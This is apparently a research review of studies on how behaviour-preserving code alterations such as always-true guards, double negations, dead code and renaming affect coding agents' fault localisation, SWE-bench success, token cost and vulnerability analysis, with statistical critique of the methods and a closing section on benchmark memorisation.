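The team tested every finished program, which Mahmud and colleagues did not do with their variants. The altered version of the correct solution had to pass all its tests. The altered faulty version had to fail at the same point as before, and restoring the original expression had to repair it. This makes it unlikely that a recipe introduced a second bug, though one could remain in behaviour that the tests don't exercise (the median was 99 checks per problem).

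The agents ran on three models, OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6 and the open-weight Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion parameters. The prompt said that the program contained one injected bug and asked for the one line most likely to contain it, but didn't mention the rewriting. In the first of three settings, the agent could only read the problem description and the code. In the second, it could also run scripts and use a debugger, and in the third, the prompt urged it to do so. The experiment had two runs for each combination of model, program and setting, 65,376 in total.

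Without tools, Luna 6 found 98.2% of the faults in the unaltered programs and 96.7% in the altered ones. Qwen 3.8 fell from 98.8% to 97.9%, and Sol 6.1 stayed at 99.9%.

In these figures, an answer is correct if it names any line of the faulty statement, because the recipes split that statement over several lines in 47% of the altered programs. If only the exact line had counted, Luna 6 would have scored 89.4% on the altered programs. The lenient standard seems fair, because in a blind check of 135 answers that were correct only under that standard, the agent's explanation described the real fault in 133.

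The Distractors recipe is the closest to the main study's always-true guards, and it barely reduced accuracy, even though it made a typical program five times as long. A model that thought a guard's condition was false would conclude that the code inside never ran and would probably report the guard as the bug, but this evidently happened very rarely. A correct line number doesn't show whether a model worked out that the guards were harmless or ignored them.

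### Blaming the double negation

Almost all the lost accuracy came from Control flow and Maximal mix, the two recipes that rewrite loops and double-negate conditions. Here is an invented program in the style of the first. It should count the orders of at least 50:

```python
def count_free(orders):
    n = 0
    it = iter(orders)
    while True:
        try:
            total = next(it)
        except StopIteration:
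            break
        if not not (total >= 50):
            n += 2
    return n
```

The bug is `n += 2`, which should add 1. An agent that blames the line with `not not` has raised one kind of false alarm, because that alteration is harmless.

Without tools, Luna 6 gave 116 wrong answers on these two recipes and Qwen 3.8 gave 79. Daxerer and colleagues counted 91 of Luna 6's errors and 66 of Qwen 3.8's as new, meaning that the same agent had found the fault in both of its runs on the unaltered program. Luna 6 named a condition with a double negation in 71.4% of its new errors, and Qwen 3.8 did so in 68.2%. Such conditions made up only 7.8% of the lines under Control flow and 4.4% under Maximal mix.

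That is 65 of Luna 6's 91 new errors. If the errors had been spread evenly over all lines, between 4 and 7 would have been on a double negation. For Qwen 3.8, the count is 45 of 66, compared with between 3 and 5 for an even spread.

Comparing with chance is a weak test, because some lines are more suspect than others. An `if` with a comparison in it is a more natural place for a bug than `n = 0`, so wrong answers might name conditions even without the double negation. Counting only new errors helps, because the agent had twice seen the same condition without the double negation and had found the real fault both times. Two runs aren't many, though, since an agent with a 10% chance of failing would still get both right 81% of the time. A better baseline would be the share of wrong answers that name an ordinary condition in, for example, the renamed programs.

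Even with that reservation, the difference is large enough to conclude that the doubly negated lines made the models suspicious. Daxerer and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Some of their injected faults add or remove a `not`, and the models are told to expect a bug, so a model that only reads the code can mistake the extra `not`s for the bug. An always-true guard is easier to rule out because it is separate from the program's own logic, while `not not (total >= 50)` contains a comparison that could be wrong.

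The result seems at odds with the impression of Mahmud and colleagues that agents overlook double negation more easily than some other alterations. Both can be true, because an agent looking for a bug elsewhere may pass over two small words that it would notice if it were checking twelve lines for something wrong.

It's less clear how the models interpreted the line. A model may have seen that `not not` was strange and guessed that someone had tampered with it, or it may have misread the two negations as one and concluded that the condition was backwards. It would report the same line number in either case. Each agent also submitted an explanation, which a person could use to sort the 110 cases in a day or two, but the team's published check of explanations covers only correct answers.

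We can't attribute the whole loss of 2.1 to 3.8 points to double negation, because the same two recipes also rewrote the loops. We can rule out the dead code and split expressions in Control flow, because Distractors has them too and did no measurable harm. That leaves the rewritten loops and the double negations as the most likely causes. A model that misread a rewritten loop might still have cited the strangest condition in the code, so it could have blamed a double negation for an error that the loop caused.

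Testing two more recipes, one with only the loops and one with only the double negations, would settle this. Running all three models twice on 1,220 such programs without tools would cost under $30, based on the team's cost figures.

These errors were also rare. In 2,436 runs per model on the two recipes, Luna 6 newly blamed a double negation 2.7% of the time and Qwen 3.8 did so 1.8% of the time. In the great majority of runs, the models found the fault despite the alteration.

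### Running the program

Most of the remaining errors disappeared when the agents could run the code. An agent that suspects the condition in `count_free` can call the function on `[60]` and get 2 instead of 1. This shows that the condition let the order through as it should, so the fault must be in the amount added.

In the setting that urged models to use the tools, accuracy on altered programs rose from 96.7% to 98.8% for Luna 6 and from 97.9% to 99.2% for Qwen 3.8. Their errors fell by 63% and 61% overall, and by 79% and 77% on Control flow, where the double negations had caused errors. Sol 6.1 stayed at 99.9%.

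Urging agents to use the tools multiplied the tokens by 14.7 to 27.0, the time by 5.3 to 7.7 and the price by 3.4 to 5.0, depending on the model. When use of the tools was optional, the agents used the debugger in only 0.2% to 6.2% of runs on altered programs but still got most of the benefit. Luna 6 gained 1.5 points and Qwen 3.8 gained 1.3.

Running code accounts for only part of the gain. When tool use was optional, Luna 6 called no tool in 87.9% of its runs on altered programs, and in a rough breakdown these runs accounted for about half of its improvement. Daxerer and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from that breakdown because the agent decides when to use a tool.

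Tools complicate a test of careful reading. When the agents ran scripts on altered programs, between 57.9% (Qwen 3.8) and 99.8% (Sol 6.1) of the scripts called the program under test. An agent that runs the program can learn that it behaves correctly without working out what `not not` does. Agents in a repository can nearly always run code, so a correct patch there is even weaker evidence of how they read a particular line.

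### What earlier models missed

A year or so earlier, harmless edits worsened models' judgements far more. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, gave ten models 750,013 tasks based on 1,307 Python and Java programs. Whenever a model found an injected fault, they altered the program without changing its behaviour and asked the same model again, and it missed the fault in 78% of cases.

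Misleading variable names did the least harm, and the models still found 29.0% of the faults. They found 25.6% with misleading comments and 20.4% with dead code. One car simulation had a wrong offset in its vertical movement. The team added a block that never ran, containing a function for logging sensor values, and the model identified the logging call as the fault. The Distractors recipe also includes this kind of dead code, but there it misled almost no models.

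In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found an off-by-one error in a program that places queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The team then renamed the main function `howManyQueens`, gave the board variable a misleading name and added a comment that misdescribed one of the functions. The model then blamed a line that stores finished solutions instead.

Measured the same way as the earlier study's results, Luna 6's 91 new errors on the two hardest recipes are just under 4% of its runs on faults it had found both times in the original code. For Qwen 3.8 the figure is about 3%. Daxerer and colleagues name three possible reasons for the gap: their programs are much shorter than the earlier study's, which averaged 250 lines, most of Haroon and colleagues' models date from March 2025, and the 78% counts only faults a model had found before.

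Luck, the third reason, could by itself produce much of the 78%. If a model finds any given fault on 30% of attempts, at random, and we ask it again about the faults it found the first time, it will miss about 70% of them even though the programs haven't changed. A model that always finds the same 30% of faults would miss none. The real models were weak enough for this to matter. Llama 3.1, for example, initially found between 6% and 16% of faults, depending on the language and type of fault. Asking twice about the unaltered programs would show how much of the 78% the edits caused.

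Luck can't explain all of the study's results. As the team increased the number of times it applied an edit within a program from one to eight, average accuracy fell from 42.9% to 29.3% in Python and from 15.8% to 8.6% in Java. The position of the fault also mattered. Of the faults that models found, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% were in the last.

Studies of repair had similar results. Daxerer and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Li, Jiang, Sun and Zhang on 438 single-function bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects. After harmless transformations, the models produced 49% fewer correct patches. Many of their edits, too, changed the alterations themselves, either inserted dead code or rewritten conditions. *HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026) applied eight transformations to short faulty Java functions and tested five existing models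 trained specifically for repair. According to Daxerer and colleagues, these models' performance fell most when local variables were renamed, a change that barely affected the three newer agents.

### Telling harmless edits from harmful ones

A model told that the code contains one bug has to report something as the bug, and can't answer that a line is strange but harmless. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) allowed for that answer by mixing edits that change behaviour with edits that don't.

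Each of 418 short Python programs received between one and five edits from a list of nine. Four of the edits change behaviour: swapping plus with minus and times with divide, negating a `True` or `False`, swapping `and` with `or`, and reversing comparisons. The other five preserve it and resemble the transformations of the main study: renaming a variable, adding an unused assignment, adding an `if` block that never runs, swapping the two sides of a comparison, and turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. No program received more than one behaviour-changing edit.

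This produced 67,658 pairs of an original and an edited program. The team tested five models on 4,500 of these pairs. In half of them, the edited program behaved the same as the original. The models first had to say whether the two programs behaved the same. If the behaviour differed, they had to pick the responsible edit from the list. Finally, they had to reconstruct every edit in order.

| Model | Same behaviour? | Which edit changed it? | All edits in order |
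|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.7% | 93.5% | 26.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2% | 97.1% | 39.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.7% | 54.4% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 22.7% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.5% | 61.1% | 20.0% |

None of these is a current frontier model, yet the best two almost always recognized when every edit in a set was harmless. Mistral usually detected that an edit had changed the behaviour but picked the wrong edit nearly half the time, so a yes-or-no question isn't enough.

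GPT-4.1-nano answered "different" for nearly every pair. It recognized 99.3% of the pairs that behaved differently but only 11.6% of those that behaved the same. Part of this bias came from the prompt, whose worked example had "different" as its answer, but without the example the model still recognized only 31.2% of the pairs that behaved the same. A test with only behavior-changing edits would have missed the bias and made the model look highly accurate.

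Recognition also depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. Without a worked example, Qwen3 named the responsible edit in 43.5% of cases when it answered directly and in 93.5% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. With five edits in the program, the same instruction raised the rate from 18.2% to 91.3%. The model had the knowledge in both conditions but needed to write about the code to use it. An agent fixing a bug isn't told to reason about a guard it happens to pass, so it wouldn't be surprising if it often failed to notice edits that it could identify when asked.

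The last task was hard for every model. GPT-OSS-120B reconstructed 99.2% of single edits, 62.6% of pairs and 1.1% of sequences of five. Five independent steps at 99.2% each would all succeed about 96% of the time, so compounding errors can't explain the drop. The score doesn't distinguish missed edits from edits listed in the wrong order, although the team accepted every order that leads to the same program. Still, a model can correctly judge the total effect of several edits without being able to list them. A tester who asks an agent to list every odd line can therefore expect an incomplete list.

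This task is easier than spotting an alteration in a repository because the model sees the original next to the edited version and only has to compare them. An agent working in a repository sees only the altered code, so it has to recognize from experience that people don't write `if 4 > 1`.

### Predicting what the code returns

Another way to test a model is to ask it what a function returns for a given input. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) did this in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, using CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. In one experiment they kept the original inputs but altered the code, either by swapping operands and blocks, exchanging `for` and `while` loops and inserting dead code, or by giving the variables common but irrelevant names. In another they tested the original functions with ten new inputs each.

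If a model does worse on altered code, the alteration may be the cause, but if it does just as badly on a new input to the original code, something else is the cause.

| Model | Original | Rewritten code | Renamed variables | New inputs, original code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |

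(The new inputs cover the 684 functions for which the team could generate ten. The models' scores on the original inputs to those functions differed from the first column by less than half a point.)

GPT-5 Nano lost 9 points when the code was rewritten and almost none when only the input changed, so the rewritten code was harder for it to follow. Gemini 3 Pro shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points when the code was rewritten, but it lost nearly as many when only the input changed, so we can't call the drop a failure to cope with altered code.

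When Spiess and colleagues changed only the prompt, telling the models to track types and to consider that the code might raise an error, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original functions and inputs fell from 99.1% to 76.2%, level with its score on new inputs. One possible explanation for GPT-5.2's near-perfect score under the first prompt is that it remembered the published examples.

Telling a model to consider errors can also make it much better at predicting them. On inputs that make the function crash, GPT-5.2 predicted the right error in 14.8% of cases with the benchmark's usual prompt, which asks for an output and never mentions errors. When the prompt included a sentence about errors and an example, it was right in 80.6% of cases. This is probably the clearest published case of a model that does something well only when asked to, though it concerns crashes rather than strange code.

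### How people compare

People also lose accuracy on altered code, so a model's loss of accuracy doesn't prove that it reads carelessly. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared seven small models with 50 computer science students from an earlier study. The students and the models predicted the output of the same 20 short Python and JavaScript functions, in their original form and four obfuscated forms.

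One of these forms replaced the names with meaningless ones, and another with misleading ones. A third flattened the control flow by cutting the function into blocks and using a state variable to decide which block runs next. The last combined flattening with meaningless names.

| Reader | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Flattened | Flattened and renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
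| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% | 34.2% | 31.1% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% | 33.0% |

The students as a group did worse as the obfuscation got heavier. The two strongest models declined in roughly the same way, except that misleading names hurt their performance much more than the students'.

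The most experienced students even scored higher with misleading names than on the original code. Le and colleagues suggest that experts rely less on names and more on structure, and note that no model showed the same gain. The suggestion is reasonable, but the percentages fit just 17 correct answers out of 42 on the original code and 15 out of 27 with misleading names, so the difference could easily be chance.

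The team also asked whether models and people find the same items hard. For the four models trained to reason, the rank correlation with the students' accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.47, compared with 0.02 to 0.10 for the other three. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation but answered only about 4% of the questions correctly, so a higher correlation did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

The comparison is a limited guide to coding agents because its models have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that coding agents use, and its readers were undergraduates. None of the obfuscations was a guard or a double negation. Professional reviewers and current models don't seem to have been tested on the same planted guards, so we don't know what detection rate a careful human would reach.

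### From the short program to the repository

All these studies measure recognition indirectly. Models have to locate a fault, judge whether two programs are equivalent, or predict what a function returns, and they can do each correctly without recognizing anything as odd. Still, the results make it unlikely that a strong model fails to mention a simple alteration because it can't understand the code. Sol 6.1 found 99.9% of the faults in programs full of always-true guards and double negations, which would be hard if it couldn't work out what those guards and negations did.

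The evidence is less direct for the models in the main study, because Daxerer and colleagues tested none of them. The closest evidence comes from Daxerer's earlier master's thesis on obfuscated LeetCode programs, in which Qwen 3.6 repaired 78.0% of the bugs from the code alone and 94.8% when it could also run and debug the program. That model may still be unable to follow some altered code.

In the hand-read runs, Claude Opus 4.5 simplified the complicated guards in qutebrowser, so it could evidently understand them, but it never mentioned the alterations in Requests. If the guards in Requests were no harder, it probably either didn't notice the alterations or didn't report them. This is an inference from two runs on different code, which is far from a measurement of the gap between what the model can understand and what it notices or reports.

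A tester could measure the gap by giving one model the same set of functions in three settings. In the first, the tester shows the model each function on its own and asks which conditions, if any, have no effect on what the program does. Half the functions should be unaltered, so that "none" is often the right answer and a model like GPT-4.1-nano can't score well by flagging a condition every time. In the second, the tester asks the same question about all the text the model received during a real run, with the function somewhere in the middle. In the third, the model does the ordinary bug fix and isn't asked the question.

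Suppose the model recognizes the guard in 98% of cases when it sees the function alone and in 80% when it sees the whole run, but mentions it in only 30% of bug fixes. The surrounding text would then account for 18 points of the shortfall. In practice this effect could be large, since the models Haroon and colleagues tested did much worse near the end of a program. The other 50 points would come from the agent's task being to fix a bug rather than inspect the code, either because it didn't look closely at the guard or because it saw no reason to mention it.

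## Effects on success and effort

The main study has 16 configurations, one for each combination of scaffold, model and benchmark. In 13 of them, Mahmud and colleagues found a lower resolve rate on altered repositories than on the originals, and in 6 the 95% interval for the mean drop excluded zero. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. The other three configurations improved, each by less than a point. The alterations therefore usually reduced these agents' success only slightly, even though some would look bizarre to a reviewer.

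### Which agents lost most

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Resolve rate on originals | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE agent | 89.05% | 1.34 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.20% | 1.88 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE agent | 76.35% | 1.88 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.33% | 3.65 points |

Mini-SWE agent, the simpler scaffold, lost less on both benchmarks, although it was the stronger scaffold only on Verified. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that it is more robust, but the evidence is thin. The difference between the two scaffolds' losses is half a point on Verified and 1.8 points on Pro, where a rough upper bound on its standard error is 1.9. Opus also accounts for nearly all of mini-SWE agent's loss on Pro. The four models' drops there total about 7.5 points, of which the other three models contribute only 0.8. In OpenCode, every model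 lost at least 2 points on Pro.

The models' ranking by robustness changed with the scaffold and the benchmark. On Verified, Qwen lost the least of the four models in mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) but the most in OpenCode (5.5). MiniMax lost 2.7 points on Verified in mini-SWE agent and 0.5 in OpenCode. In mini-SWE agent, Opus lost 1.8 points on Verified and 6.7 on Pro, but it lost the least of the four on Pro in OpenCode. Kimi lost a point or less in three of its four configurations and 4.2 points in the other.

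Mahmud and colleagues call this a "jagged" frontier and argue that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and workload. That may be right, but four drops of a few points each would often change order if the experiment were repeated. The standard error of a single drop is probably between 1 and 3 points, so MiniMax's change could easily be noise. Qwen's difference of 5.3 points is harder to dismiss, though it stands out partly because it is one of the largest differences among many comparisons.

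The models ranked in the same order by resolve rate before and after the alterations in three of the four combinations of scaffold and benchmark. In the fourth, MiniMax and Qwen swapped places, but they had started only 0.2 points apart.

### A few tasks account for much of the loss

Three tasks accounted for about two thirds of Opus's 6.7-point drop. Its mean drop on the other 23 tasks was about 2.5 points.

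Two of the three are from Open Library, an online book catalogue, and we have a plausible cause for those. In one run on that project that we read by hand, Opus searched for a word from the issue and got lost among the decoys that contained it.

Opus resolved the third task, from the chat client Element, 50 points less often on the altered copies, the largest drop of the three. This is puzzling because Element is mostly TypeScript, and the transformations only change Python. For SWE-bench Pro, Mahmud and colleagues required a project to have at least one Python file that their tool could alter, so in Element they may have altered only a few scripts that have nothing to do with the bug. A difference of 50 points between two sets of 20 runs would be surprising for one task chosen in advance, but less so as one of the largest differences among hundreds. Or something else about the altered copies,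 such as an extra commit, may have affected the agent, but someone would have to read those runs to find out.

There are 432 pairs of resolve rates, one for each task in each configuration. The rate was lower on the altered copies in 144 pairs, higher in 79 and the same in 209. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only 14 pairs, and some of those were improvements. On a task from the plotting library seaborn, the resolve rate was 55 points higher on the altered copies for MiniMax in OpenCode and 35 points higher for Qwen in mini-SWE agent.

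If the alterations had no effect, rises and falls would be equally likely, and a split as uneven as 144 to 79 would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments. The altered copies were therefore harder for the agents overall, but we can rarely tell which individual tasks became harder. No task had worse results in all eight pairings of scaffold and model, but one from qutebrowser and one from Ansible had worse results in seven, which makes them good candidates for a larger test.

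### How much of a difference is chance

An altered run can fail because the variant is hard or because the agent was unlucky. Agents can be very erratic even when the alterations play no part. One issue from the forum software NodeBB requires a change that breaks a unit test but also forbids changing the unit tests. Qwen, Kimi and Opus all kept trying to satisfy both requirements without making progress. In another run, an agent hit the same failing test, left its code as it was, and passed.

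Mahmud and colleagues ran each variant once to average out both kinds of luck. They based this choice on the formula (Kσ² + ν)/R for the variance of the estimated resolve rate.

Let p be the agent's chance of resolving a particular variant. Over all variants, p has mean μ and variance σ². Run the agent K times on one variant and record the share of runs that succeed. That share varies because variants differ in difficulty, which contributes σ². It also varies because K runs are a small sample. For a fixed variant this second part is p(1 − p)/K, and ν is the average of p(1 − p) over variants, so

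variance of one variant's share = σ² + ν/K

A budget of R runs pays for R/K variants. They are independent, so averaging their shares divides the variance by R/K:

variance of the estimate = (σ² + ν/K) / (R/K) = (Kσ² + ν)/R

Repeating runs on the same variant reduces the noise in that variant's share, but it leaves fewer variants to average over. Suppose that the mean success rate is 0.7, σ² is 0.04, ν is 0.17 and there are 20 runs:

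| Runs per variant (K) | Variants | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.0105 | 10.2 points |
| 2 | 10 | 0.0125 | 11.2 points |
| 5 | 4 | 0.0185 | 13.6 points |
| 20 | 1 | 0.0485 | 22.0 points |

In this example, σ² and ν must add up to 0.21. They are the two parts of a run's total variance, which is μ(1 − μ) = 0.7 × 0.3 because each run either succeeds or fails.

A tester can't estimate σ², the variance in success probability across variants, from one run per variant. An agent that always resolves 70% of the variants and never resolves the rest would produce the same kind of data as an agent with a 70% chance on every variant, even though their robustness is very different. To tell them apart, the tester needs at least two runs on some variants, and can then estimate σ² from the covariance between runs on the same variant.

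A drop in success rate is noisier than a single success rate because the baseline has sampling error too. With success near 0.7 in both groups and 20 runs in each, the standard error of one task's drop is about 14.5 points. A 95% interval extends about 28 points either side, which is why so few single tasks gave a clear result. If all 26 Pro tasks were like this, the standard error of their mean drop would be 2.8 points, and detecting a true drop of 2 points 80% of the time would take about 16 times as many runs. The real figures are somewhat lower because agents resolved some tasks in almost every run, and those tasks add little noise.

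In a small study, noise can easily look like an effect. *AgentXploit* (2026) presents a system that looks for ways to attack AI agents, starting from their source code. In one test, its researchers ran 20 tasks three times each, before and after renaming functions, classes and variables, removing comments and moving files. The success rate fell from 71.7% to 68.3%. Of the 60 pairs of runs, 39 succeeded both times, 15 failed both times, four succeeded only before the changes and two succeeded only after. If the changes had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 2, in either direction, would happen 69% of the time. The result is consistent with no effect, but also with a moderate one.

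### Sixteen comparisons on a fixed set of tasks

Six of the 16 intervals exclude zero at the 95% level, far more than the 0.8 we would expect if the alterations had no effect. But even with no effect, there would be a 56% chance of at least one false positive among the 16, so it would be unwise to rely on any one of the six. No pairing of scaffold and model had a clear drop on both benchmarks.

The intervals also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because Mahmud and colleagues resampled the runs within each task but kept the tasks fixed. They therefore show how much the result might change if someone reran the same 28 or 26 tasks, which is less than it might change with new tasks. Opus's drop on Pro would have been less than half as large if the sample had missed three tasks.

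The choice of tasks could have produced part of the drop. The team kept only tasks that Opus had already solved on the original repository. Now suppose that the original is just one more version of the code, no easier on average than the altered ones, and that the agent's chance of success varies between versions as in the example above. If a tester keeps a task only when one run on the original succeeds, the originals that remain are easier than average. Their mean success rate is

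μ + σ²/μ = 0.7 + 0.04/0.7 ≈ 0.757

The altered versions still average 0.70, so the tester measures a drop of almost 6 points even though the alterations do no harm on average. Running the original another 20 times doesn't remove this drop, because the original's advantage comes from its code rather than from luck in the first run.

We don't know how large σ² was in the main study. If selection mattered, it should have affected Opus the most. Opus did have the largest drop, but in the same scaffold it lost only 1.8 points on Verified, and on Pro in OpenCode it lost the least of the four models. A tester can avoid the problem by selecting tasks based on results from a rewritten copy that appears in neither group of runs.

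Selecting tasks that Opus solved also makes the models hard to compare. Opus starts with a high resolve rate on these tasks, so its rate can drop a lot, while a model that already fails a task on the original code can't do worse on a variant.

### Cost and steps

The alterations affected effort more widely than success. Mahmud and colleagues compared the cost of resolved runs only, so that long failed runs couldn't inflate it. On Verified, the cost rose in all eight configurations, from 4.0% for Opus in mini-SWE agent to 22.9% for MiniMax in OpenCode, and every interval excluded zero. On Pro, it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode and hardly changed in mini-SWE agent. Including failed runs gave similar results, and the largest increase was 25.4%.

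Success and cost didn't always change together. Success fell the most for Opus in mini-SWE agent on Pro, where the cost over all runs changed by −0.1%.

Most of the added cost on Verified came from a higher cost per step, which rose in 12 of the 16 configurations. The number of steps never rose by more than 9.9% there. Input per step rose in 13 configurations. We should expect both increases when files get longer, because in mini-SWE agent the model receives everything so far as input at every step. If an altered file is 300 tokens longer than the original and the agent opens it at step 5 of a 30-step run, those tokens are part of the input for the remaining 25 steps. That adds 7,500 input tokens without any extra steps, although providers often charge less for repeated input.

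Opus in mini-SWE agent on Verified, by contrast, took 19.8% fewer steps on altered repositories but wrote more than twice as many tokens per step. Each step cost 30.4% more, so the total cost still rose by 4.0%. Perhaps Opus responds to untidy code by reasoning at greater length and combining several commands in one action.

Two results make that explanation less certain. Opus took 6% to 39% fewer steps on all 28 tasks, even though the variants differ enormously in how much they change. On Pro, with the same model and scaffold, the reduction was only 1.3%. If the alterations caused the reduction, it would probably vary more on the first benchmark and be larger on Pro. Some other difference between the original and altered runs might be responsible, such as a change in how the provider served the model. Alternating the two kinds of run would help rule that out.

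Chen and colleagues found similarly sized changes when they used only one of their four kinds of alteration, rewriting the code near the bug. With mini-SWE agent on Verified, three models' resolve rates fell by 1.2 to 2.8 points, steps rose by 6% to 13%, and input tokens rose by 14% to 40%.

### Why extra effort isn't evidence of noticing

An agent that uses more tokens on an altered repository has probably encountered the alterations, but it may not have noticed any of them. A `for` loop rewritten with `iter` and `next` takes up more lines, as does a loop with a repeated body. These lines add tokens whenever the scaffold displays them, even if the agent never finds them strange. Decoys add results to the agent's searches, and it may open a few more files to check them, as it would with any irrelevant match.

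A lack of extra effort is just as hard to interpret. Swapped operands add no text, so an agent can read dozens of them without extra effort. An agent can also recognize `if 4 > 1` as pointless in one sentence of reasoning and move on.

A tester could separate the effect of length from that of oddity by adding a third group of repositories, padded with ordinary-looking code such as a log message or a redundant local variable. The padding would match the altered copies in the number and positions of added tokens. If the agent's effort rises by 12% on the altered copies and 11% on the padded ones, almost all of the increase comes from length. If it rises by 12% and 3%, some of the increase comes from the strangeness of the code, although the agent may just find the code harder to follow without noticing that it is odd.

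### When extra effort becomes failure

Extra effort can appear as higher token use or as lower success, depending on how many tokens the agent is allowed. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, studied security puzzles in which an agent has to recover a secret string, the flag, from a program with a deliberate weakness. They took 16 Python puzzles that strong models could already solve and produced 24 equivalent versions of each, including the original. They checked that the known solution still worked on the generated versions. They tested nine models in 13 configurations, some with extra reasoning. Each configuration tried every version five times, for a total of 24,960 runs, each limited to 200,000 tokens.

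| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Renamed variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added dead conditionals or redundant `try` blocks | 95.1% |
| Added unused functions | 94.3% |
| Added loops that never run | 88.5% |
| All four kinds of addition | 64.0% |
| Renaming and all four kinds of addition | 55.7% |
| Heavy obfuscation with encrypted strings and compressed code | 28.4% |

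Each kind of addition reduced success only slightly on its own, but combining them reduced it a great deal. If their effects had been independent, the combination would have left success at about 82%. The amount of added code doesn't explain the difference, since the tool kept the combined version to roughly the size of a version with a single kind of addition. The tool did allow later additions to go inside earlier ones, such as a useless function inside a loop that never runs, and this nesting may be harder for agents to dismiss. Mahmud and colleagues also combine three transformations in each variant, but they spread them over a whole repository.

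The agents made 4,440 tool calls on the originals, 4,535 on the renamed versions and 8,776 on the versions with all four additions. Across the experiment, 97.9% of failures came from reaching the token limit and only 1.1% from submitting wrong flags. With a higher limit, some of the failed agents would presumably have succeeded by using more tokens, though Honarvar and colleagues didn't test this. A drop in success is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the limit.

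### Natural rewrites in vulnerability analysis

Rewrites that look like ordinary development can also make agents fail much more often. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find a security flaw in a C or C++ project and produce an input that crashes the project. They had seen an agent succeed on one commit and fail on a neighbouring commit with the same flaw, so they wondered whether ordinary development could hide flaws from attackers.

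The team collected recurring kinds of edits from about 2,000 real commits and used the 21 most common, such as moving repeated code into a shared function or replacing branches with a lookup table. A language model applied them to the projects. The team then rebuilt each project, ran its tests and checked that the input known to crash it still did. This standard is looser than the main study's. Some of the edits add checks or locks, which can change what a program does in cases the tests don't cover.

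Success fell from 32.8% to 20.4% on average across six pairings of model and scaffold. The strongest pairing, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, fell from 63.3% to 36.8%. Zhu and colleagues also tested it on six conventional rewrites, where it averaged 49.7%. Renaming lowered success to 23.3% and turning loops into recursion lowered it to 31.6%, but the other four rewrites, including dead code, averaged 60.8%, close to the original rate.

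Renaming therefore lowered success by about 40 points here and by less than one point in the security puzzles. The puzzles are short programs that an agent can read in full. In a large project, an agent relies on names to decide where to look, and Zhu and colleagues mention confusing names as a reason for the effect.

A larger budget didn't close the gap. On the six edits chosen for a closer look, raising the limit from $2 to $8 per task brought success to about 42%, while success on the original code stayed at 63%. In a sample of 109 failed runs, only 20% had exhausted the budget. In the other 80%, the agent stopped after producing an input that triggered no flaw. In the puzzles, by contrast, agents rarely submitted a wrong answer.

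These numbers probably come from only a few tasks. Zhu and colleagues describe a pool of 186 tasks, but most of their success rates are exact multiples of one thirtieth, which is what ten tasks with three runs each would produce. Each task would then account for 10 percentage points of a success rate. The gap stayed between 32.8 and 34.8 points as the team increased the runs per task from one to nine, but repeating the same tasks doesn't test whether the gap would hold on others.

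The selection problem from the main study is stronger here. Zhu and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had solved, and their observation about neighbouring commits suggests that success varies a lot between equivalent versions, so they may have started with versions that happened to be easy. They also applied four of the edits in reverse to four tasks, for instance by copying shared functions back to where the code used them, and success fell from 50% to between 0% and 33%. If both an edit and its opposite make a flaw harder to find, the original version may have been unusually easy.

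Selection is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because the other five pairings, whose results the team hadn't used to choose the tasks, also did worse on average. Zhu and colleagues could measure how much of the decline selection explains by starting from a randomly chosen commit with the same flaw instead of the one the agent had solved.

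## Whether the agent reads the code or remembers it

SWE-bench takes its tasks from popular public projects, so a model's training data probably includes the code, the bug report and the developers' fix. An agent can then produce a correct patch partly from memory. This is a problem for any test of careful reading, because an agent that can recall which line to change has little need to study the code around it.

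### What models know without seeing the code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models a project's name and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed the fix. The best model, OpenAI's o3, named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

Some issues mention the file, and anyone who knows a project well can often guess where a bug is. The team therefore repeated the analysis without the issues that contained file paths or import statements, and compared several sets of tasks:

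| Tasks | o3's accuracy |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 47% |

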